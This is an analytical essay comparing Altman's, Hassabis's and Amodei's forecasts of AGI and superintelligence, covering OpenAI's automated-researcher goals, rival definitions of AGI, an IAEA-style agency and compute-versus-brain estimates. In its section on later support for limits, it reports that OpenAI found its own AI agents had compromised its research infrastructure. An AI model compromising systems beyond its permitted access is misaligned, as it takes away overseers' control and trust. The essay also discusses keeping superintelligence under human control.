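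In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started. He said that systems that could work out new insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The gluon formula came six weeks into 2026, so he can fairly claim to have been right about insights. His robot prediction looks less accurate. In a July 2026 podcast, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he put robots' "ChatGPT moment" two to three years away. This is not quite the same prediction, however, because a robot can do useful work before it becomes popular. In the same podcast he again called AGI "very close" and said that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model, was near the threshold.

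Altman's dates had moved, but in June 2026, four months after the New Delhi summit, Fortune still ran the headline *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article also describes his rivals as expecting it sooner.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI's research goals are easier to check because they have dates. As Cawley (2026) recalls in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Altman announced in October 2025 that the company wanted an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that it might fail completely. The later goal falls almost exactly "a couple of years" after the New Delhi keynote. Altman did not connect that goal to his date for superintelligence in the speech, but the date may well have come from it, since an automated researcher could work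 on its own successors.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, with one agent-workday equal to eight hours of running time. The median researcher's daily agent use would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

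These figures show heavy use, but the success rates are more informative because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing of value. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers still chose what to work on and which results to pursue, and OpenAI doubted that overall progress would speed up as much as its measurements of coding and experiments. The result is consistent with "intern", since interns also need supervision, but OpenAI set and defined the goal and measured its own progress towards it.

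A second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, is subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which recalls Hassabis's "jagged intelligences". Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models efficiently. An automated researcher would have to do much more, including deciding which questions are worth asking. At the start of September, OpenAI reported only "strong progress" toward having one by March 2028.

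### What he concluded from the forecast

Altman spent most of his keynote on how the world should prepare. He argued that spreading AI widely was "the only fair and safe path forward", and that control by a single company or country "could lead to ruin". He said some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", but he would not. He said sharing control meant accepting that some things would go wrong so that no single thing went "mega wrong".

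Altman himself raised a difficulty with this argument. If powerful AI is widely available, more people can misuse it, and he expected open-source biological models that could help people create new pathogens. His answer was resilience, meaning defenses throughout society as well as safer models, but he did not describe the defenses. A vaccine usually takes longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread, so resilience against pathogens would require a lot of work before an outbreak.

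It is also unclear how far OpenAI would share power. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT, but the company decides what its models will do, who may use them and at what price. Altman acknowledged that people need "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth. He suggested that people would probably need superintelligence to help design fair ways of governing it, so they would have to build it before they knew how to control it fairly. He returned to the question of who will hold power in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April. OpenAI has also described a safer future as one with broadly distributed power and a "resilience ecosystem".

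Altman also wanted to release AI gradually. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. The company releases each new level of capability so that people can use it, understand it and decide what to do next. He thought this had worked "surprisingly well so far". The approach works best when the public has roughly the same models as the developer. But the day after the keynote, he suggested that OpenAI was using more capable models internally. If those models speed up research, the gap between what the company has and what society has adapted to could widen.

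### An IAEA for AI

Finally, Altman said that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly when circumstances change. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample it, and leave seals and cameras to detect anyone moving it between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot force it to comply. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

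In some ways AI resembles nuclear technology. Training the most capable models requires advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could find the data centers and count the chips, much as they count centrifuges in a uranium enrichment plant.

But a trained model is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. An inspector looking at racks of chips also cannot easily tell whether they are being used to run a model for customers or to train a more dangerous one. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, so it can design inspections to detect when that much goes missing, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent quantity for AI.

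The politics may be harder still. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and choose which sites to offer. An AI agency with the same exemption would be of little use, because the United States and China lead in AI and would be the most important countries to inspect. The agency would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and it was established three and a half years later, while Altman was speaking less than three years before the end of 2028.

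He had been making this comparison since at least May 2023, when he published an essay with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. The Decoder reported that they wanted this only for systems more powerful than any existing technology. In New Delhi, Altman was vaguer, mentioning coordination and quick responses but not inspections.

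### His later support for limits

By September 2026, Altman was more openly worried about the speed of AI development. Amodei had urged the industry to slow down because AI's capabilities might grow faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier". He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, and told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. These remarks appear in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), an ANI report carried by webindia123. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

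Altman still worried about concentrated power. In mid-September he described a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026). Slowing AI down can itself concentrate power, because the simplest way to do it is to let fewer people build AI.

OpenAI had recently learned how hard it is to slow down in practice. In July it discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its newest class of model, after finding signs of dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models,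 which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction may have made Astra safer to work on, but it hardly reduced total computing in the research that OpenAI analyzed.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably shares its makers' intentions, might be a problem, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than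 lose control of the future to it.

According to webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), OpenAI suggested measuring such a limit with *perplexity* and other tests, and called perplexity the closest thing it had to an IQ for models. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to four.

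This lets developers compare models, provided they use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. It is much less useful for comparing models with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even small models of the time beat people at this task, and those models were plainly not superintelligent. Perplexity alone could not show how far ahead of people a model was in science or strategy. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismissed the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair as long as companies can raise the limits themselves, but it would have less force if an outside body had to approve each increase.

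Altman returned to the subject in a podcast released on 6 December, saying that we are "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer foresee or control what happens. He was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. In the interview quoted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he said his confidence that a company could start this process and "nothing goes wrong for people" was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far self-improvement could go, and *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to agree on them.

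He also said such limits seemed more important to him than giving everyone access to new models before companies used them for automated research. In New Delhi, wide access and gradual release had been his main answers to superintelligence. He still supported both in December but no longer thought they were enough.

Altman did not give a new date on the podcast. He expected the next generation of models, with enough computing power and feedback, to invent things that had been impossible before, possibly including nanobots and a space elevator. But he thought the order of events could be very hard to predict, according to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), and he told the hosts he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He thought AI was improving too quickly for people to have good intuitions about what it would do next, and he had not become more skeptical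 of it.

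## How can superintelligence be predicted sooner than AGI?

In New Delhi, Altman thought early superintelligence might arrive around early 2028, while Hassabis put AGI in the early 2030s. These forecasts seem out of order because writers on AI usually treat AGI as the easier goal, reached when a machine matches people, and superintelligence as a later stage, reached when that machine or its successors improve enough to outperform everyone.

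Altman and Hassabis both expect AGI before superintelligence, and Altman thinks AGI is already close. The order reverses only when Altman's date for superintelligence is compared with Hassabis's date for AGI. The two may expect AI to improve at different rates, or they may have different standards for what counts as AGI or superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differing definitions, and some of it to disagreement about the evidence.

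Altman and Hassabis seem to have disagreed less about what AI could do than about how much it must be able to do to count as AGI. Their disagreement was about the present, so different rates of progress cannot explain it. In February 2026 both were describing the same generation of models. Altman thought AGI was close because of what these models could already do, while Hassabis thought it was years away because of the abilities they still lacked. Altman may have had OpenAI's unreleased models in mind, but Hassabis could see unreleased models too.

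But the expected pace also mattered. Hassabis shortened his forecast during 2026 while apparently keeping his definition, so he must have come to expect faster progress. In February, the middle of his longer range was more than four years after Altman's date for early superintelligence, but by October the middle of his new range was only about a year after it. Expectations about pace probably account for most of the gap between the two forecasts, but the definitions explain how someone could expect superintelligence first without contradiction.

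### Three different bars

In his keynote, Amodei set a third bar, AI that surpasses the cognitive capabilities of most people for most things. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he thought this was "only a small number of years" away. He said AI had been improving exponentially for ten years, in "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) He also said we were "increasingly close" to a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a group of AI agents that outperform most people at most tasks and work together far faster than people can. Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026) reports the same forecast.

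Dario Amodei had given specific years before. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites his 2024 prediction that the "country of geniuses" might exist as early as 2026. After the Paris summit in February 2025, he said it would possibly come in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. In Davos in January 2026, he still thought the earlier dates would not be far wrong.

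"A small number of years" could mean 2027, 2029 or 2030, so the New Delhi forecast is much harder to prove wrong. His call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down suggests he still thought very capable systems were near.

His standard was also lower in New Delhi than in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which introduced the phrase. The geniuses in the essay were smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, while those in the keynote only had to be better than most people at most things. A person who met that second description would be talented but not usually a genius. He may have been simplifying for a five-minute speech, but AI could meet the easier description years before the harder one.

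| Speaker and term | Range of abilities | Standard of comparison | Forecast in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, AGI | Every human cognitive ability, used reliably | Human brains, including those of the greatest scientists | Maybe within five years, or five to eight |
| Altman, superintelligence | Running a major company, or scientific research | The best executives or scientists | Early versions may be a couple of years away |
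| Amodei, country of geniuses | Most things, plus coordination at superhuman speed | Most people | "Only a small number of years" |

A system that met Hassabis's bar would almost certainly be better than most people at most things, so it would come close to meeting Amodei's. But a system could meet Amodei's bar and still have serious weaknesses, because he only said "most". Amodei could therefore expect his country of geniuses before Hassabis's AGI even if the two agreed about how fast AI was improving.

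AI could meet Altman's standard for superintelligence before or after it meets Hassabis's standard for AGI. A system might do better research than any scientist while lacking some other human abilities, or it might have every human ability and still not surpass the best scientist at research.

Altman joined his two examples with "or", and they require very different abilities. A chief executive has to remember years of dealings with people, judge whom to trust and change long-term plans when circumstances change. This takes much of the continual learning and planning that Hassabis says is missing, so a system that could outdo every executive would probably already be close to AGI as Hassabis defines it. A mathematician can sometimes start from a written problem and finish with a written proof. So if superintelligence comes before AGI, it will more likely be as a scientist than as an executive.

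### OpenAI's economic definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is demanding because the systems must outperform people, not merely match them. But it does not specify which people, and a system might outperform the average accountant long before it outperforms the best one.

The definition also leaves open what counts as work. Much of the world's paid work is physical, such as building, cooking and nursing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also point out that some kinds of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Economic value also depends on whether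 people use a system, and laws or customs could prevent a system from doing work it could do well.

Altman's reasons for calling AGI close would not satisfy the charter's definition, because a system that can act as a doctor or do some new research does not necessarily outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI has also put less emphasis on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles Altman published in April as less concerned with AGI than the charter was, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that he increasingly prefers to call the goal superintelligence. He may prefer that term because he thinks AGI is almost here and needs another word for what comes next.

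### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis measures performance and the other measures generality, the range of tasks a system can do.

There are six levels of performance. Level 0 has no AI, and a Level 1 or "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A Level 2 or "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the higher levels as the 90th percentile for Level 3 or "Expert", the 99th for Level 4, and better than every human for Level 5 or "Superhuman". Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so researchers rate a system's written English against that of fluent English speakers.

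A general system's level depends on the minimum it achieves on most cognitive tasks, though it can be far better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1 because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not yet at most other tasks.

"Levels of AGI" said that many earlier definitions of AGI corresponded to its Level 2, but that OpenAI's fitted Level 4 better. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about what every model can do and still expect AGI many years apart. The paper's September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

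According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the grid has several levels of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

Google DeepMind followed the grid with a testing plan in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report a system's percentile in each faculty instead of a single score. The researchers conclude that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

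This is close to Hassabis's emphasis on breadth, but easier to satisfy at the top end because a sample of ordinary adults is unlikely to include an Einstein. The plan also has no separate test of creativity, which the researchers thought would be difficult to isolate and measure objectively, so a system could do well in all ten faculties without showing the "true creativity" that Hassabis wants.

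Not all of his colleagues use his definition either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough guide, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should take a tenth of the time or less.

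Under these definitions, superintelligence cannot come before AGI, because a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything must also match the median person at most things. But a system could do better research than any individual scientist and still fall far short of superintelligence as defined here, so the definitions do not show that Altman's forecast was contradictory.

### A score for AGI

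In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on human cognitive tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The researchers scored two OpenAI models this way.

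| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, but scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes the continual learning that Hassabis considers missing. The retrieval score includes a penalty for making things up. The scheme leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so its scores do not directly predict which jobs AI could take over.

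GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved every famous theorem in the subject would get the same score. That cap is reasonable for a test of whether AI matches an educated adult, but it means the score cannot be used to detect superintelligence.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90 even if it forgot each day's work overnight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging because a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give GPT-5 zero. That seems too low for such a useful model, but the ordinary average is too high if the missing ability is essential.

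As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the official scores are out of date. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later commented on the article that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model could score 95 and still miss half the points for long-term memory storage.

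### A system that proves theorems but fails puzzles

Suppose an AI system has proved several famous conjectures that the world's best mathematicians could not, but still fails some visual puzzles that a child can solve, such as finding the rule behind a pattern of colored squares. Whether it counts as AGI or superintelligence depends on whose definition you use.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? |
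|---|---|
| Hassabis's AGI | No. It lacks an ability that people have. |
| Altman's superintelligence, as a scientist | Arguably yes in mathematics, though not necessarily in other sciences. |
| Altman's superintelligence, as an executive | Nobody can tell from its proofs. |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | Possibly. It may fail some tasks if it beats most people at most others and its agents coordinate well. |
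| OpenAI's charter | Possibly. Few jobs depend on these puzzles, but it must outperform people at most paid work. |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | It is superhuman in a narrow field. Its general level depends on most other tasks. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Not AGI. It gets 10 for mathematics but loses points elsewhere. |
| Genewein and colleagues' superintelligence | No. It must be superhuman at virtually everything. |

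So Altman could call this system an early superintelligence while Hassabis denied that it was AGI, and both would be using their own terms correctly. The mathematical part of the example is no longer hypothetical, since Genewein and colleagues cite a proof made by AI that settled a famous question about fluid flow in 2026.

Superintelligence in one field can come before AGI because AI's abilities improve unevenly, which Hassabis calls "jagged intelligence." AGI in his sense arrives only when the slowest ability to develop reaches the human level, while superintelligence in one field arrives when the fastest passes the best human. If AI surpassed every mathematician in 2026 but did not learn from experience as well as people until 2031, it would be superintelligent in mathematics five years before it was AGI. It would still have matched ordinary people in mathematics before surpassing the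 best mathematicians.

Morris, Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, and colleagues measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each test, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. They cap extreme results. The spread of the resulting numbers is the model's "jaggedness index", and zero means that the model is equally far above or below the human average on every test.

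In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2 on a difficult mathematics contest, where humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That put it 1.99 standard deviations above the average for people who were already good at mathematics. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, about one standard deviation below. Together, these results give a jaggedness index of 1.50. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the index was 0.91, mostly because its puzzle score rose to 75%. Two tests are far too few to show that AI in general is becoming less jagged, but they show that a particular weakness can disappear quickly.

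Some weaknesses may also be less serious than they look. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given the problems as text instead of images. Enlarging some visual puzzles without changing their logic caused a big drop in performance. The models seem to have more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. We don't deny that a blind mathematician has general intelligence, so it may seem unfair to deny it to AI because of poor vision. But a blind person can learn and adapt in many other ways, and a system that also lacks long-term memory is much more limited.

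Superintelligence can also be defined too loosely. If superhuman ability in one field were enough, AlphaGo would have been superintelligent in 2016. Altman must mean something broader, and scientific research is much broader than Go. But a superintelligence that has to master more fields will probably need more of the abilities Hassabis says are missing, which makes it less likely to arrive before AGI.

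For governments, a system's particular abilities may matter more than whether AGI or superintelligence comes first. Morris and colleagues think that highly jagged systems could transform society before AGI arrives, provided their weakest abilities are good enough for them to be useful. A law that took effect only when AI matched people at everything could therefore come too late for a system that was already superhuman at hacking or biology. The researchers expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced AGI might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

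### What they would still disagree about

If Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all used Hassabis's definition, much of their disagreement over AGI might disappear. Altman has admitted that literal AGI would need many medium-sized breakthroughs, and by October 2026 Hassabis expected it in two to three years. Amodei's forecast would be harder to convert to that definition, because a system could be better than most people at most things and still lack the hardest remaining abilities.

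Altman and Hassabis might disagree more about a superhuman scientist. Hassabis thinks choosing which questions to ask is probably the hardest part of science for AI. People chose the question behind the physics result that Altman apparently had in mind. A machine that can answer any question a scientist gives it would be enormously valuable, but Hassabis could reasonably deny that it was a better scientist than the person asking.

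The other main disagreement is over whether AI can do outstanding research before it has all the abilities Hassabis wants. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning probably needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, while ordinary research and engineering could fix most other weaknesses. If an automated researcher could find that breakthrough, superintelligence in AI research would come first and help to produce AGI. But if the researcher needs continual learning to make major discoveries, people will probably have to solve that problem themselves, and AGI is more likely to come first.

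## Could data centers hold more intellectual capacity than humanity by the end of 2028?

Nobody can test Altman's claim about data centers without a unit for "intellectual capacity", and he did not give one in the keynote. He repeated the claim in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) paraphrased him as predicting that cognitive capacity inside data centers would overtake human capacity outside them, potentially by late 2028. That version makes clear that the comparison is with people, not with phones and laptops outside data centers, but "cognitive capacity" is no easier to measure than "intellectual capacity".

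Some of his other remarks suggest that he thinks of intelligence as work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. In July 2025 he said that OpenAI had cut "the cost of each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold every year for five years, according to Fortune (2025). He also described a programming task that would once have taken an expert days, but that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar's worth of tokens. In New Delhi he said it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models).

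Work is the hardest thing to estimate, though, so this section begins with two cruder measures: the operations that brains and chips perform, and the words that people and models produce. The calculations below use other people's figures, but the arithmetic that combines them is new and does not come from OpenAI.

### Raw processing

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computing capacity is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal about once every one to ten seconds on average. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 computer operations to imitate what each signal does. Multiplying the number of synapses by the signals per second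 and the operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

After comparing several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match what a brain can do. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ each come to 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

The figures for chips are much firmer. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the five largest designers have sold and converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). The newest total, from *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), puts the tracked stock at 21.3 million H100-equivalents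 at the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. At that rate, the world's AI chips could perform about 4.2 × 10²² operations per second at the end of 2025, and humanity's capacity was 190 times as great.

That lead is shrinking quickly. Total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. If it kept growing at that rate for three years from the end of 2025, it would reach about 374 million H100-equivalents, or 7.4 × 10²³ operations per second, by the end of 2028. Whether that would exceed humanity's total depends almost entirely on the estimate used for the computing power of a human brain.

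| Operations per second in one brain | In eight billion brains | Comparison at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | Data centers ahead about 9 times |
| 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²³ | Roughly equal |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | People ahead about 11 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | People ahead about 1,100 times |
| 10²¹ | 8 × 10³⁰ | People ahead about 11 million times |

On the lowest estimate, data centers probably overtook humanity during 2026. On Carlsmith's central estimate, they would do so around the middle of 2031 if growth continued at the same pace. The growth rate matters much less than the choice of estimate. If data center capacity only doubled each year, humanity would be ahead by a factor of 24 at the end of 2028 instead of 11. If it tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, humanity would be ahead by a factor of seven.

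The chip total is also uncertain, though much less so than the estimates for the brain. Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could mostly be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total leaves out smaller chip designers, includes chips that have gone out of service, and counts chips on delivery, though some aren't installed until months later. It also assumes theoretical peak performance, which real programs rarely reach.

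The bigger problem is that counting operations doesn't measure intellectual capacity. One H100 performs twice as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but few people would say that a single chip from 2022 has the intellectual capacity of two people. Carlsmith said his figures assumed the right software, which might be very hard to write. The comparison would give the same result whatever software the world's AI chips ran.

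### Words and tokens

Counting words avoids the question of how brains work. In a study published in *Science* in 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded samples of the speech of 396 university students in the United States and Mexico, and estimated that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. Students may talk more than most people, and babies certainly talk less. If everyone on Earth spoke that much, humanity would produce about 3.8 quadrillion words a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). At three quarters of a word per token, that is 5.1 quadrillion tokens.

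Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month. That is already more than two and a half times as much as all of humanity says aloud.

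However, "processed" tokens include everything a model reads, such as the user's question, attached documents and earlier conversation. If reading counts for models, listening and reading should count for people too. Epoch AI assumes that, for ordinary requests, a model reads about eight tokens for each one it writes. On that assumption, all the providers together wrote about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month, a little under a third of human speech.

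AI output will probably overtake human speech soon. It would have to grow about three and a half times to match speech, and both Google's total and the worldwide total have been growing roughly seven to ten times a year. Growth may have slowed more recently. In the third quarter of 2026, developers who build on Google's models were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through them, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). But even at 40% a quarter, output would grow almost fourfold in a year, enough to overtake speech within about a year of the Exponential View estimate.

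Another way to estimate output is to calculate how much the chips could produce if there were enough demand. Epoch AI modeled this for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. Serving hundreds of users together is more efficient, because a single fetch can give each of them a token. But the chips also have to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

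The answer depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 test runs on real hardware, taken from a collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It then estimated that the Blackwell chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. That is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 640,000 tokens a month.

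Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, or about 39 over three years. By the end of 2028, data centers could then generate between 10 and 400 times as many tokens as people speak. Altman's claim would then be true even without superintelligence.

The result is so much more favorable than the first one because people say very little for the amount of processing they do. Averaged over 24 hours, 16,000 words is about one token every four seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ for each token it speaks. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, plus some more to take account of the conversation. The brain uses roughly 60,000 times as many, but most of them go to activity that never becomes speech, including seeing,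 moving, remembering and nearly all private thought. Reasoning models write out much of their thinking as tokens, which count toward the total.

Token counts also treat every token as equally valuable. Altman said in a livestream that the heaviest user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is as many tokens as 156,000 people speak in a month, although most of them were probably input. A little over six years earlier, the company's top user used only about 100,000 a month. Today's top user is no doubt more productive, but surely not a million times more productive. A token from a small model that summarizes search results also counts as much as one from a mathematical proof.

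### Useful work

If Altman meant work, the natural unit is a person. Amodei has used this unit, and Fortune connects Altman's March remark with a warning from Anthropic that each AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. One can estimate how many workers the world's chips could replace by dividing the number of tokens the chips could generate in a day by the number needed to do an expert's daily work.

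The first number follows from Epoch AI's estimates. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, about average for coding agents, the Blackwell chips could generate 6 billion tokens a second, or about 520 trillion a day. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, they could generate about 43 trillion a day.

Nobody knows how many tokens a day it would take to replace one person's work, but there are clues. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users will accept, and an agent writing at that speed for eight hours produces about a million tokens. Meta's employees also used about a million output tokens each per day, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the high end, Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 along with the input. These engineers still did part of the work themselves, so replacing one of them might take even more.

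After three years of growth at 3.4 times a year, the number of expert-equivalent workers at the end of 2028 would be as follows.

| Length of each request | If an expert's day takes 1 million tokens | If it takes 25 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25,000 tokens of input | 20 billion | 800 million |
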